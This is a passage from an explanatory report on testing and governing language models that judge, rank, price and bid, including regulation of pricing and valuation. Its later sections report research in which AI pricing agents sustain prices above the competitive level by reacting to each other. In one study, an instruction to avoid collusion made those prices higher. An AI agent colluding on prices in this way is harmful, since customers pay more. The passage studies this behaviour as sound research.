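Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that researchers worry too much about this kind of inconsistency. In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between two nearly equal items is close to a coin flip, so a judge is expected to reverse its answer sometimes. If the items' strengths differ by only 0.1, the two results are almost equally probable, and a reversal does little damage to the ranking. If they differ by 3, the stronger item is 20 times as likely to win as to lose, and a reversal is a serious error.

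The study tested six small models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and on 200 student essays with human grades. Each model compared every pair in both orders. The table shows the results for readability, where "closest" and "furthest" refer to the quarters of the pairs with the smallest and largest differences in the teachers' ratings.

| Judge | Same answer in both orders: closest pairs | Same answer in both orders: furthest pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
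|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

In an extreme case, swapping the order of the two items changed Gemma 3 4B's answer for 78% of all pairs, compared with 22% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet Gemma's final ranking was almost as accurate. Across both tasks, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with a model's consistency on pairs whose items were furthest apart, but only 0.25 with its consistency on the closest pairs. These correlations come from just 12 combinations of model and task, so their exact size is uncertain.

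Brocai and Becker also found almost no complete circles, perhaps partly because they treated a pair as a tie if the model's answer changed with the order. Pokharel and colleagues asked about each pair once per run, in a random order. If a model tended to pick the first of two similar patients, the random order would decide the winner, and three such results could form a circle. Many of their circles may therefore come from near-ties, which supports Brocai and Becker's argument.

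### When only the top of the list counts

Brocai and Becker judged the models on whole rankings, but a shopper buys one product and an employer interviews only a few people. Suppose a model ranks 100 applicants perfectly, except that it reverses the top ten. Its rank correlation with the true order is still 0.998, but the tenth-best applicant is in first place. If the model instead reverses places 6 to 15, the correlation is the same, but half the names on a ten-person shortlist are wrong.

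Scoring errors may be less likely to change who ranks first than who gets the last place on a shortlist. If the true scores of the 100 applicants follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the best two are about 3.6 points apart on average. Neighbours around tenth place are only about 0.6 points apart, and those in the middle about 0.25. An employer who interviews the 11th-best applicant instead of the tenth loses little, but the applicant who misses the interview loses much more, as with cutoff decisions.

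Shopping agents have less protection because a search has usually selected similar products before the agent sees them, so the whole list may consist of near-ties. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) studied how models choose between two software tools. When the listings were identical, one small OpenAI model chose the tool listed first 72 percentage points more often than the other. When only one tool could do the job, the order made no difference to that model. This fits the view that position effects are concentrated in near-ties, but a 72-point gap means that the model picks the first tool about 86% of the time and an equally good competitor 14% of the time.

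Such errors average out only if the order changes. If a marketplace always lists the same tool first, every near-tie goes to the same seller. Users lose almost nothing, but the other seller could go out of business. The favoured position also varies by model and task. In another part of the study, Claude chose the second of two neutral listings 79% of the time, while other models usually chose the first. Brocai and Becker found that when changing the order altered GPT-5.4 mini's answer, the model nearly always favoured the first text when judging readability and the second when judging essays.

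Position can also outweigh a large difference in price. With two of the three models that Allouah and colleagues tested, a product in the top row could sell as well as an identical one in the bottom row that was priced about half as high. A customer who asked either model for the better buy could easily pay much more than necessary.

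## Testing a model's valuations and repairing them

A company can test for these faults before launch, because a language model can answer thousands of test questions cheaply. The company needs to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or the prompt, since one extra sentence in a prompt can change all the model's prices. The tests also have to compare the model's answers with real sales, bids or other outcomes, because consistent answers can still be wrong.

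### Choosing the items and questions

The test items should come from the task itself, such as real listings at the prices customers will see. Ford and colleagues designed their audit so that others could repeat it with their own items. A random sample may contain few pairs of similar listings, where a small error changes the choice. The tester should therefore add more of these pairs and note how common they are in practice.

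The tester should then fix the questions, the number of repeats and the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to keep changing the wording until the model passes. Ford and colleagues fixed their prompts and statistical tests before analysing the full runs, and left the pilot answers out of the results. In their study of taxes for cleaner water, Alexander and Kling also saved some of their predictions in a dated record before collecting the answers.

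The right number of repeats depends on the smallest gap that matters. A check of the item-value identity combines three averages: one for each item and one for the direct comparison. If single answers have a standard deviation of s and each question gets n answers, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × s × √(3/n).

If the standard deviation is $20, asking each question 15 times gives a margin of about $17.50, and asking it 47 times reduces the margin to $10. With enough repeats, a tester could detect a gap of a few cents, so the size of each gap matters more than whether it is statistically significant.

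### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

The next tests change something irrelevant and check that the answer stays the same. The software should run each comparison in both orders and store the two results separately, because averaging them can hide a position effect. It should also show the model the same item under two labels, as in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*.

To test whether wording changes a model's answers, Andrews suggests defining the problem formally first and then writing several descriptions of it. Starting from a formal definition makes it easier to keep the facts the same in every version. Conflicts between the model's answers count as violations.

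The instructions about how to answer also need testing. Alexander and Kling asked four models for the highest tax a household should accept. Compared with asking for the figure alone, letting the model reason first multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. A company that plans to launch a model with reasoning therefore needs to test it with reasoning.

Other changes should affect the answer, and the tester can often predict the direction without knowing the correct value. Alexander and Kling made four such predictions about six models:

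- **More of the same thing.** A policy that delivers everything another policy does, and more, should be worth at least as much. The models broke this rule once, by an amount that noise could explain.
- **Distance.** Cleaning the family's own river basin should be worth more than cleaning a distant one. This held in all 33 comparisons that the researchers could score.
- **A larger region.** Cleaning a region that contains the family's basin should be worth at least as much as cleaning the basin alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed this in five of eight comparisons. In one case, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied a value of $919 a year for the region and $1,620 for the basin inside it.
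- **Income.** A richer family should be willing to pay at least as much. Willingness to pay never fell with income in 69 comparisons.

These failures are harder to explain as unusual preferences because the models were advising a family. An adviser is mistaken to recommend paying less for a policy that does more than for one that does less.

A hotel-booking company could test whether adding a free breakfast lowers the model's valuation of a room, and whether a different booking reference changes it at all. The test needs a wide enough range of prices. Alexander and Kling's highest tax was $3,000, so they couldn't score a comparison if the model would accept that much for both policies.

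### Comparing valuations with real outcomes

Companies can check a model's prices against actual sales, its bidding estimates against resale prices, and its credit scores against repayments. They can also check whether the model's stated uncertainty matches its errors. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, all now old, on homes in King County in the US, Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. For each home, the models estimated a price and gave a range that should have had a 90% chance of containing the real price. The ranges were too narrow and missed the real price too often. A company should therefore measure a model's errors instead of relying on the model's own estimate of them.

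Outcome records have gaps. A shop knows the final price only of items that sold, and a bank sees repayments only from applicants it accepted. The bank could fill part of the gap by accepting a small random share of applications just below its cutoff. Old public records may be in the model's training data, answers included, so sales from after its training period are a safer test.

Providers can also change a model without changing its name. Alexander and Kling could access the two newest models in their study only under undated names, so they can't be sure that runs a week apart used the same version. A company can ask the model the same small set of questions every day and repeat the full tests if the answers shift.

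### Setting the pass mark

The company can't judge how serious a $20 gap is without knowing its effects. For prices, it can calculate the lost profit. For bids, it can calculate the loss from auctions it would win by bidding too much or lose by bidding too little. For cutoffs and rankings, it can count the decisions that change and estimate the harm to the people affected and to itself.

Errors in opposite directions may have different costs. A mortgage lender that overvalues a house may be unable to recover its loan, while one that undervalues it may only lose a customer. *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features* (Hossain, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites Hjort and colleagues (2022), who argue that training should penalise a model's errors in a way that fits the decision. The pass mark used to test the model should fit the decision too.

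The pass mark is the highest cost of error at which the new system is still better than the current one. The company also has to allow for luck in the test. If 30 independent cases produce no reversed decisions, the true reversal rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. With no reversals in 300 cases, it could still be up to 1%.

### An invented audit of three bicycles

In this invented example, a shop wants to price used bicycles at whatever a model predicts a buyer would pay. The shop estimates from past sales that a pricing error of e dollars loses e²/100 dollars of profit, so a $10 error costs $1 and a $30 error costs $9. An employee now sets the prices, which costs the shop $4 per bicycle, including losses from the employee's errors. The pass mark for the model is therefore an average loss of $4 per bicycle, which corresponds to a typical error of $20.

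The shop asks about three bicycles and repeats each question four times. Both bicycles in each offer-pair query are listed at $250, so the answer should equal the difference between their values.

| Question | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | $190, $210, $200, $200 | $200 |
| Value of B | $260, $240, $250, $250 | $250 |
| Value of C | $330, $310, $320, $320 | $320 |
| From A to B | +$70, +$90, +$80, +$80 | +$80 |
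| From B to C | +$60, +$80, +$70, +$70 | +$70 |
| From A to C | +$130, +$150, +$140, +$140 | +$140 |

B's item value is $50 above A's, but the direct answer for the difference is $80, a gap of $30. The gap is $20 for A and C, and there is none for B and C. The direct answers for A to B and B to C add up to $150, $10 more than the direct answer for A to C. Single answers have a standard deviation of about $8, so the margin of error on each gap is about $14. The $30 and $20 gaps are probably real, but the $10 gap could be noise.

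The shop can't tell from these gaps which answers are wrong, so it checks its sales records. According to the records, the best prices are $170, $240 and $310. The model's item values are too high by $30, $10 and $10, which would cost the shop $9, $1 and $1. The average loss would be $3.67, just under the pass mark.

Because sellers write the descriptions, the shop then tests the effect of wording by rewriting each description at greater length without changing any facts. The model's average values rise to $230, $265 and $325, and the average loss rises to $14.83. If half the sellers write long descriptions, the overall average loss is $9.25, more than twice the pass mark, so the shop decides not to launch.

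The system would have passed a test that used only the original descriptions. A real audit would need far more than three bicycles, because one unusual item can determine the result of such a small test.

### What each repair fixes

The shop could try several repairs, which solve different parts of the problem.

| Repair | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Average repeated answers | Sampling noise | Effects of wording, and errors common to every answer |
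| Use the probabilities of all possible answers | Some sampling noise, and ties caused by rounding | The same |
| Keep to one form of question | Conflicts between forms in the live system | Errors in the chosen form |
| Fit one set of values | Conflicts among the questions asked | An error common to every item value |
| Train the model to choose rationally | Violations of the rules used in training | Consistent but wrong preferences |
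| Have the model extract facts, and a conventional model set the price | Price changes caused by wording that leaves the extracted facts the same | Wrong or missing facts, and outdated sales data |

Averaging more answers would do little to correct the bicycle shop's valuations. Each average already has a margin of error of only about $8, while the longer description made the model's value for bicycle A $60 too high.

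**Using the probabilities.** *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a model's most probable score with the probability-weighted average of all its possible scores. It tested four models, all now old, on pairs of texts that people had judged. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored each text separately without reasoning first, using the average raised accuracy on one test set from 84.0% to 88.0%.

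Much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. In the same test, GPT-4o's most probable scores were equal for 17% of the pairs, and the weighted average favoured the better text in 72% of those. The gain was smaller when the model reasoned first, because reasoning commits it to one line of argument and narrows the spread of scores. The method is harder to use for prices, since a dollar amount can take several tokens. The method also can't correct a bias caused by the wording, because that bias shifts the probabilities themselves.

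If the bicycle shop used only item queries, the live system would never produce the $30 conflict, but the shop would lose a warning sign. A list with one item query per bicycle can never fail the self-consistency test, because any set of answers is itself a set of values. The shop should therefore use the form that best predicts its sales for the live system, and continue to use the other forms in tests.

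The least-squares method used in the audit of six models, which is closely related to HodgeRank, fits one set of values to the three bicycles: $187.50, $257.50 and $325. These are too high by $17.50, $17.50 and $15. The average loss falls from $3.67 to $2.79, but the average overestimate stays at $16.67.

Offer-pair queries give information only about differences in value between items, so the overall level of the fitted values comes entirely from the item queries. If the answer to every item query is $100 too high, every fitted value will also be $100 too high.

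Ford and colleagues gave all questions equal weight. They note that giving less noisy questions more weight could be more efficient if one set of values fits the model's answers. If it doesn't, the extra weight may go to an answer that the model repeats reliably but gets wrong. They didn't test whether fitted values are closer to what people want, so the gain in the bicycle example is only an illustration.

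**Training for rational choice.** Andrews proposes measuring how far a model's choices are from those of any rational buyer, then using the result as a penalty in training. In an invented example, a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $2 and loaves $1, it buys four apples and two loaves. When apples cost $1 and loaves $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. Each time it could have bought the other basket for $8, so the choices imply that each basket is better than the other.

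The method scores these choices by shrinking the budget used in the comparison until the contradiction disappears. This happens at 80% of the original budget, so the score is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2. The method takes little work to apply because nobody has to supply the correct choices.

Andrews cites two studies of training but reports no training experiment himself. Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced one kind of inconsistency in models' predictions through further training. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) improved a model's predictions of consumer choices by training it on artificial data from rational buyers. Neither result shows that training makes a language model's prices more accurate.

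An easy test would also leave few mistakes to train on. In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5's average score was above 0.997, but each choice involved only two goods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that models look rational in some narrow areas and fragile in others.

### Letting a conventional model set the price

The last repair in the table uses the language model only to extract facts. Hossain and colleagues applied this approach to 52,917 Australian property sales from 2021 to 2023, using a language model to extract facts such as the distance to shops, recent renovation or an urgent sale from each listing. They then fitted a conventional statistical model to the actual sales to estimate how these facts, together with details such as size and location, relate to price.

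Adding the facts from the text reduced the average error from 0.217 to 0.110 on the study's scale, and adding information from photographs reduced it further to 0.079. The choice of language model made little difference. The error stayed between 0.079 and 0.083 whether Llama 2 7B, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 2.5 Pro read the text, with the same system handling the photographs. The hotel valuations depended much more heavily on the model.

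The study doesn't include a language model that sets prices directly, so it can't show how much the division of labour helps. Geerts and colleagues did test direct pricing, and the language models were no more accurate than conventional ones. The language models also gave too little weight to location and date of sale. Showing them ten comparable sales usually helped, and a mix of nearby homes and homes with similar features worked best overall.

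Extraction also introduces errors. In a check of 200 listings, Llama 2 7B produced useful facts for 162 and GPT-5.6 Luna for 189. Vague promotional language was a common problem. Sellers may also learn which phrases raise the price, although a fixed list of facts gives them fewer ways to raise it.

The choice of facts can matter a great deal. In *GenZ*, Jojic and Jojic (2025) gave GPT-5 the details and prices of 535 American houses and asked which yes-or-no questions would best predict the price. It suggested 52 questions about features such as pools, green lawns and fenced yards. A statistical model that used the answers had a median error of 38%.

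In their own method, a program fits a pricing model, separates the houses the model priced too low from those it priced too high, and prompts GPT-5 to describe how the two groups differ. The reply becomes a new question, and the program refits the model and regularly drops the least useful questions. The median error fell to about 12%.

Many of the questions it found were about zip codes, so an ordinary model given zip codes might have done nearly as well. The test set had only about 107 houses, and the 12% comes from near the lowest point of a curve that later rose. Even so, the comparison supports choosing facts by how well they predict real sales rather than by how relevant they sound.

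For the bicycle shop, this is probably the best repair to try. A longer description with the same facts should produce the same price, provided the language model extracts those facts correctly. The shop also has the sales records it needs to fit a pricing model, which a company selling something new wouldn't have.

### The danger of a consistent error

The main objection to these repairs is that they can make a model's answers consistent without making them correct. When the answers conflict, the company can tell that something is wrong. If it trains the model to answer consistently or stops asking one of the questions, it loses that sign of a problem, even though the error may remain. The error can then affect every customer in the same way, so it no longer averages out.

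Alexander and Kling's results show that this concern is realistic. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every test of economic theory that the researchers could score. Yet their valuations were far above those of the people in the original survey, and they rose too quickly with income. When income rose by 1%, the models' valuations rose by 1% to 2.2%, while surveys of people usually find an increase well below 1%. A model could pass such tests with a simple rule, such as spending a fixed share of the family's income. The human figures are also estimates, but only a very large error in them could explain the difference.

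The objection is weaker when the company has outcome data, because an error that is the same for every item is easy to correct. In the bicycle example, the shop could subtract the average overestimate of $16.67 from every price. With the original item values, the average loss would fall from $3.67 to $0.89. With the fitted values, whose errors are nearly equal, it would fall to about one cent. These figures overstate the benefit because the same three bicycles are used to calculate the correction and to test it. The correction also wouldn't work for the longer descriptions. But the example shows that consistent valuations are useful once the shop has used real prices to correct their overall level.

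Some evidence also suggests that training on outcomes can improve both accuracy and consistency. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the results of real events and found fewer contradictions in its forecasts, even though the training didn't target them. A company should therefore correct its model against outcomes first where it can. It should also keep some question forms out of training and tuning, because the model may learn to be consistent only on the forms it was trained on.

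### Testing against other agents

All the tests so far examine one model at a time, so they can miss problems that appear only when the model competes with others. Suppose a pricing program always copies its competitor's last price. It looks accurate and consistent when compared with past market prices. But if two sellers use it and start at the monopoly price, they will stay there indefinitely. If a competitor instead lowers its price by a cent every day, the program will follow, even below cost.

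A company can look for such behaviour in a simulation. The company needs a demand model, based on its own sales, that predicts how many customers buy at each price and how many switch to a competitor. It can then calculate the competitive price and let its agent trade for several hundred periods. The agent should have the same prompt, data and memory as in the planned launch.

The choice of competitors in a test matters as much as the choice of market. The company should include copies of its own agent, agents with a different prompt or model, and simple programs that always undercut or never change their price. It should also force one seller to cut its price, briefly in some runs and permanently in others, and record how the rest respond.

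Profit is a poor criterion for passing this test, because an agent that helps keep prices high will earn more. The company needs a separate limit on how far prices may rise above the competitive level. It should also examine the full sequence of prices, not only the average.

Simulated auctions should include several bidders that use the same language model, so that their errors are similar. The company should measure profit on the items its agent wins, to check for the winner's curse. Tests of a selling agent should also include simulated customers who repeat or reword their requests until they get a low price.

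Running too few simulations can give the company false reassurance. If prices stay competitive in all seven runs, the true share of runs with high prices could still be as large as 35%, at 95% confidence. The result also depends on the model of demand and on competitors' prompts, which the company usually can't see, so the company should vary both.

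## Limits, human review and legal duties

Tests before launch cover only the items, wordings and competitors that the tester thought of, so a company also needs controls that act while the system runs. Conventional software around the model should enforce these controls, because the model may misread a limit written into the prompt.

| Control | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
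| Price floor and ceiling | Extra or missing digits, sales far below cost | Any error inside the range |
| Bid cap and budget cap | One wild bid, or a runaway series of purchases | Steady overpayment below the caps |
| Limit on the size and speed of changes | Sudden jumps | Slow movement in the wrong direction |
| Referral of cases near a cutoff | Most decisions that sampling noise would reverse | Large persistent errors |
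| Log of prompts and model versions | Nothing at the time, but it later shows which decisions a fault affected | Everything, until someone reads it |
| Monitoring for drift | Changes since launch | Errors present from the first day, unless the company also checks outcomes |
| Stop switch | Further damage | Damage already done |

### Errors that stay inside the limits

A hypothetical company bids for pallets of returned phones in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Each pallet resells for about $1,000, and the company's software refuses any bid above $1,300. If an extra digit turns the model's reply into $10,500, the software doesn't bid. But if the model overvalues every pallet by 5%, the software bids $1,050, which is below the ceiling, and the company overpays by $50 for each pallet it wins. A budget cap of $100,000 a month limits the loss to about $4,800, but the same loss can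 recur every month.

The ceiling has to come from a source other than the model, such as recent resale prices. A cap of 110% of the model's own valuation would have allowed the $10,500 bid. Ceilings also do little to stop competing agents from keeping prices above the competitive level, since those prices can still be below the ceiling.

A limit on the speed of changes gives people time to notice a fault. But a price that is allowed to fall by 2% a day can still fall by 45% in 30 days, so the company needs a fixed floor as well. The limit also delays good changes. If a shop's costs jump by 20%, its price will take ten days to catch up at 2% a day.

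Anyone who refers cases near a cutoff to human reviewers has to decide how many the reviewers can read. At the invented bank, suppose applicants' average scores have a standard deviation of 10, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the cutoff is at the mean. Noise alone causes wrong decisions for about 9% of applicants. If the bank refers every score within 3 points of the cutoff, a person reads 23% of the applications, including about four-fifths of those errors. Widening the band to 5 points covers 95% of the errors, but a person has to read 37% of the applications. Neither band helps an applicant who deserved to pass by 3 points but lost 10 for clumsy English, because that application scores 7 points below the cutoff.

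The company can detect the steady 5% overpayment only by comparing its bids with resale prices. An alarm that compared this month's bids with last month's would miss it, because the error was there from the start. Suppose the resale prices of single pallets have a standard deviation of $200. The 95% margin of error on the average falls to $50 after 62 pallets, and the company needs about 126 for an 80% chance of detecting the problem. By then it has overpaid by $50 a pallet, or $6,300 in total, plus the overpayment on any pallets it bought while waiting for those 126 to sell.

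A useful log holds the full prompt, the model version, the settings, the raw reply, the number the software extracted and the action it took. With these records, the company can find every customer who received a price under a faulty prompt. But if the provider changes a model without changing its name, the log will show the same version before and after the change.

A stop switch needs a fallback, such as the last approved price or no listing, and software should be able to trigger the switch without waiting for a person. Stopping the system doesn't cancel purchases the company has already agreed to. Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes in October 2021 but still had to buy thousands that were already under contract.

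### Do people correct the model's figure?

Human review is usually used to correct errors that automatic limits miss. It works only if reviewers can recognise a bad valuation and are willing to change it.

In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment.

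People who saw the model's short formula were better at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely. They were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. If a company shows reviewers a language model's written reasons, they may therefore correct fewer mistakes than the company expects, although the participants in this study were not professional valuers and the model was not a language model.

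Suggested figures can influence professionals too. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, estate agents toured a real house with information packs that gave different listing prices. Agents who saw a higher listing price valued the house more highly, but only a minority named that price as an important reason.

Deferring to an automated recommendation is sometimes the better choice. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. They probably had information that the test lacked, but their errors seem to have outweighed its benefit.

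The rate at which people accept suggestions unchanged doesn't show whether review works. The merchants who approved 60% of discount recommendations without edits may have received good recommendations or may not have looked closely. Most sellers on Xianyu did not defer to the suggested price, but they owned the goods and stood to lose money. An employee who has to approve 1,000 price changes a day would need more than eight hours to spend 30 seconds on each, and has little to gain from overriding the software.

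A company can test how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors of known size among the real cases. If reviewers approve most of the valuations that are 20% too high, the review step adds little except delay. The company should also ask reviewers for their own estimate before they see the model's. An inconsistent valuation looks normal on its own, so the software could send the model both an item query and an offer-pair query and refer the case to a reviewer when the answers conflict. This requires more calls to the model and misses errors that both answers share.

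### Rules that require controls

US securities regulation offers a precedent for automatic limits. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or similarity to earlier orders. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, and review them regularly.

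The losses at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, show why alerting staff is a poor substitute for blocking orders automatically. On 1 August 2012, while processing 212 customer orders, a faulty program at the firm sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Before trading opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the market access rule.

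The market access rule doesn't require a trade to be wise or a valuation to be correct, so a broker could comply fully while its customer overpaid by 5% on every order. The rule also doesn't cover shops, hotels or online phone auctions, so for them it is only an example to follow.

The American rule on automated home valuations comes closer to requiring accuracy. It applies when mortgage lenders, and the firms that package mortgages for investors, use a computer model to value a borrower's main home. That description does not exclude language models. *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, lists the standards Congress set in the Dodd-Frank Act. Institutions must ensure "a high level of confidence in the estimates", protect against manipulation of data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, and carry out random sample testing and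 reviews. The agencies were allowed to add other factors, and they added compliance with anti-discrimination law.

Six federal agencies jointly issued the rule on automated valuation models, which took effect on 1 October 2025, according to regreport.info's *Agencies jointly issue final automated valuation rule setting quality control standards* (2024). *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), one of the six, explains that institutions must adopt policies, procedures and control systems to meet the standards. National Mortgage News' *Automated appraisal valuation rules finalized* reports that the rule sets no maximum error and lets each institution design its procedures to suit its size and risk. The rule has no explicit test of consistency, but a lender whose model gave the same house two very different values when its input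 was reworded would find it hard to claim much confidence in either.

The European Union's AI Act is the only law discussed here that mentions both accuracy and consistency. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices or assess risks for individuals' life and health insurance, or filter and evaluate job applicants. The list does not cover car insurance or most hotel prices, auction bids and product rankings.

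Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently on accuracy throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers must state the accuracy level and how they measured it, but the Act gives no number for an appropriate level. A system can also perform consistently over time while giving conflicting answers to two forms of the same question. A regulator might treat such conflicts as inconsistencies that the provider should have reduced, but this isn't clear from the text.

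The Act also makes several of the operating controls legal duties. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and companies that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Human overseers must be able to override an output or stop the system, and the system's design must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The apartment experiments suggest that this awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

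None of these high-risk duties yet applies to credit, insurance or hiring. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported its entry into force in July 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. If an exception for contracts or consent allows such a decision, the person can demand human intervention.

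### Rules about personal data and disclosure

Recent legal activity in the United States mostly concerns prices that differ between customers. On 19 August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing*. In it, the agency concedes that Congress has not given it power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. It relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

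Where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business that personalises prices should clearly disclose that it does so, on what basis, and using what types of data. Calling the price "specially selected" would probably mislead customers. A business may also break the law if it uses personal data for pricing without consent. One of the FTC's examples is a hotel that charges more because it infers from its data that the customer is travelling to a funeral.

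The proposal doesn't require a business to estimate willingness to pay correctly, so a shop could disclose its method in full and still overestimate what every customer would pay. The closest it comes to addressing accuracy is the argument that disclosure lets customers find and correct wrong information about themselves. Differences caused by sampling noise don't come from personal data, so they seem to fall outside the proposal unless the shop has implied that everyone pays the same.

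Language models make even the disclosure duty harder to meet. If the prompt includes a customer's own words, the shop may not know which of those words affected the price, so it can't accurately describe the basis for the price. Keeping the customer's words out of the prompt would avoid much of the problem.

On 23 November 2026, Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) described the statement as still a proposal. Even a final version would not bind the FTC or the public, and the agency would have to prove a breach of existing law in each case. The comment period closed on 25 September with more than 3,700 comments, according to the National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*.

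On 28 October, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data in pricing (FTC, 2026). The companies are JetBlue, Delta, United, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target (Smalley, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, 2026). The orders are compulsory, but they are part of a study and do not allege any offence. Most replies are due in mid-December, according to Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026).

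The FTC's 6(b) orders may produce the first reliable evidence of whether large companies let AI systems set individual prices. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, the personal information they cover includes a customer's willingness to pay and anything a company infers about it. The orders also define documents to include material in generative AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. A regulator could therefore see a company's record of its pricing prompts, which is a reason to keep the record accurate but doesn't justify having no record.

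American law requires shops to charge the price they display. On 26 October, the FTC and 20 states sued Dollar General, alleging that it routinely charged more at the till than on the shelf. According to Arnold & Porter, the plaintiffs cite at least 29,265 customer complaints and say the company lacked adequate safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations, and the case doesn't depend on AI. But a pricing agent that changes a price between the shelf and the till could create the same problem much faster, so the software should honour the displayed price until the sale is complete.

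Several states have gone further than requiring disclosure. Mondaq reported in August that New Jersey had banned personalised algorithmic pricing by grocery retailers and delivery platforms, and that Maryland had passed a ban for food retailers that would start on 1 October. A Connecticut law starting the same day requires disclosure, and a New York bill was waiting for the governor's signature. These laws restrict the use of data, so a shop that charges everyone the same badly mistaken price does not break them.

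### Rules about coordination

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with prices that competitors set through shared software. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more parties that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law prohibits using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

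Two shops that buy the same language-model pricing agent and give it each other's prices could well meet the definition in AB 325, but they would break the law only if there were also an agreement or coercion. Agents that keep prices high only by reacting to each other, as in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, would probably not violate it. SCOCAblog's *The Limits of Competition Regulation in an AI-Driven Market* criticizes the law for covering explicit collusion through shared tools but not conduct that looks independent. AB 325 also sets no standard of accuracy or consistency, so two sellers with terrible valuations can comply as long as they don't coordinate.

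France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has published advice instead of rules. Its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* examines the market for AI agents, including "agentic commerce", in which an agent carries out part or all of a purchase. Agentic purchasing was not yet available in France, but agents there could already recommend products. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market in May 2026.

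That concentration matters for valuations, because customers and competitors who rely on the same few models may share the models' errors. The authority was more concerned with access to data, whether services can work together, and which agent comes preinstalled, and it called for quick action on all three, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. Its consultation had also asked about algorithmic collusion, as Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority closes consultation on inquiry* notes. The authority is one of the few public bodies to have tested how agents recommend products and refer to sources, in an experiment with two agents. But its opinion creates no duty to make agents' recommendations accurate or stable, and BTW Media notes that the authority's own recommendations are not binding.

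### Certifying agents before they trade

A stricter approach is to keep AI agents out of markets until they pass a test. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes this for agents that write out their reasoning before they act.

The paper argues that competition law tolerates high prices without an agreement partly because people find such prices hard to sustain. If agents can sustain them easily, the harm grows while the evidence of an agreement disappears. The prompt can be harmless and the agent's reasoning may reveal nothing, so regulators would have only its behaviour to judge.

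The researchers tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is $1.92. When told only to maximise profit, the agents charged $1.67 on average. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, the average rose to $1.90, but their profits fell because many of their prices were above the monopoly price. GPT-5.4 responded better to similar instructions, so part of this failure comes from using a weak model.

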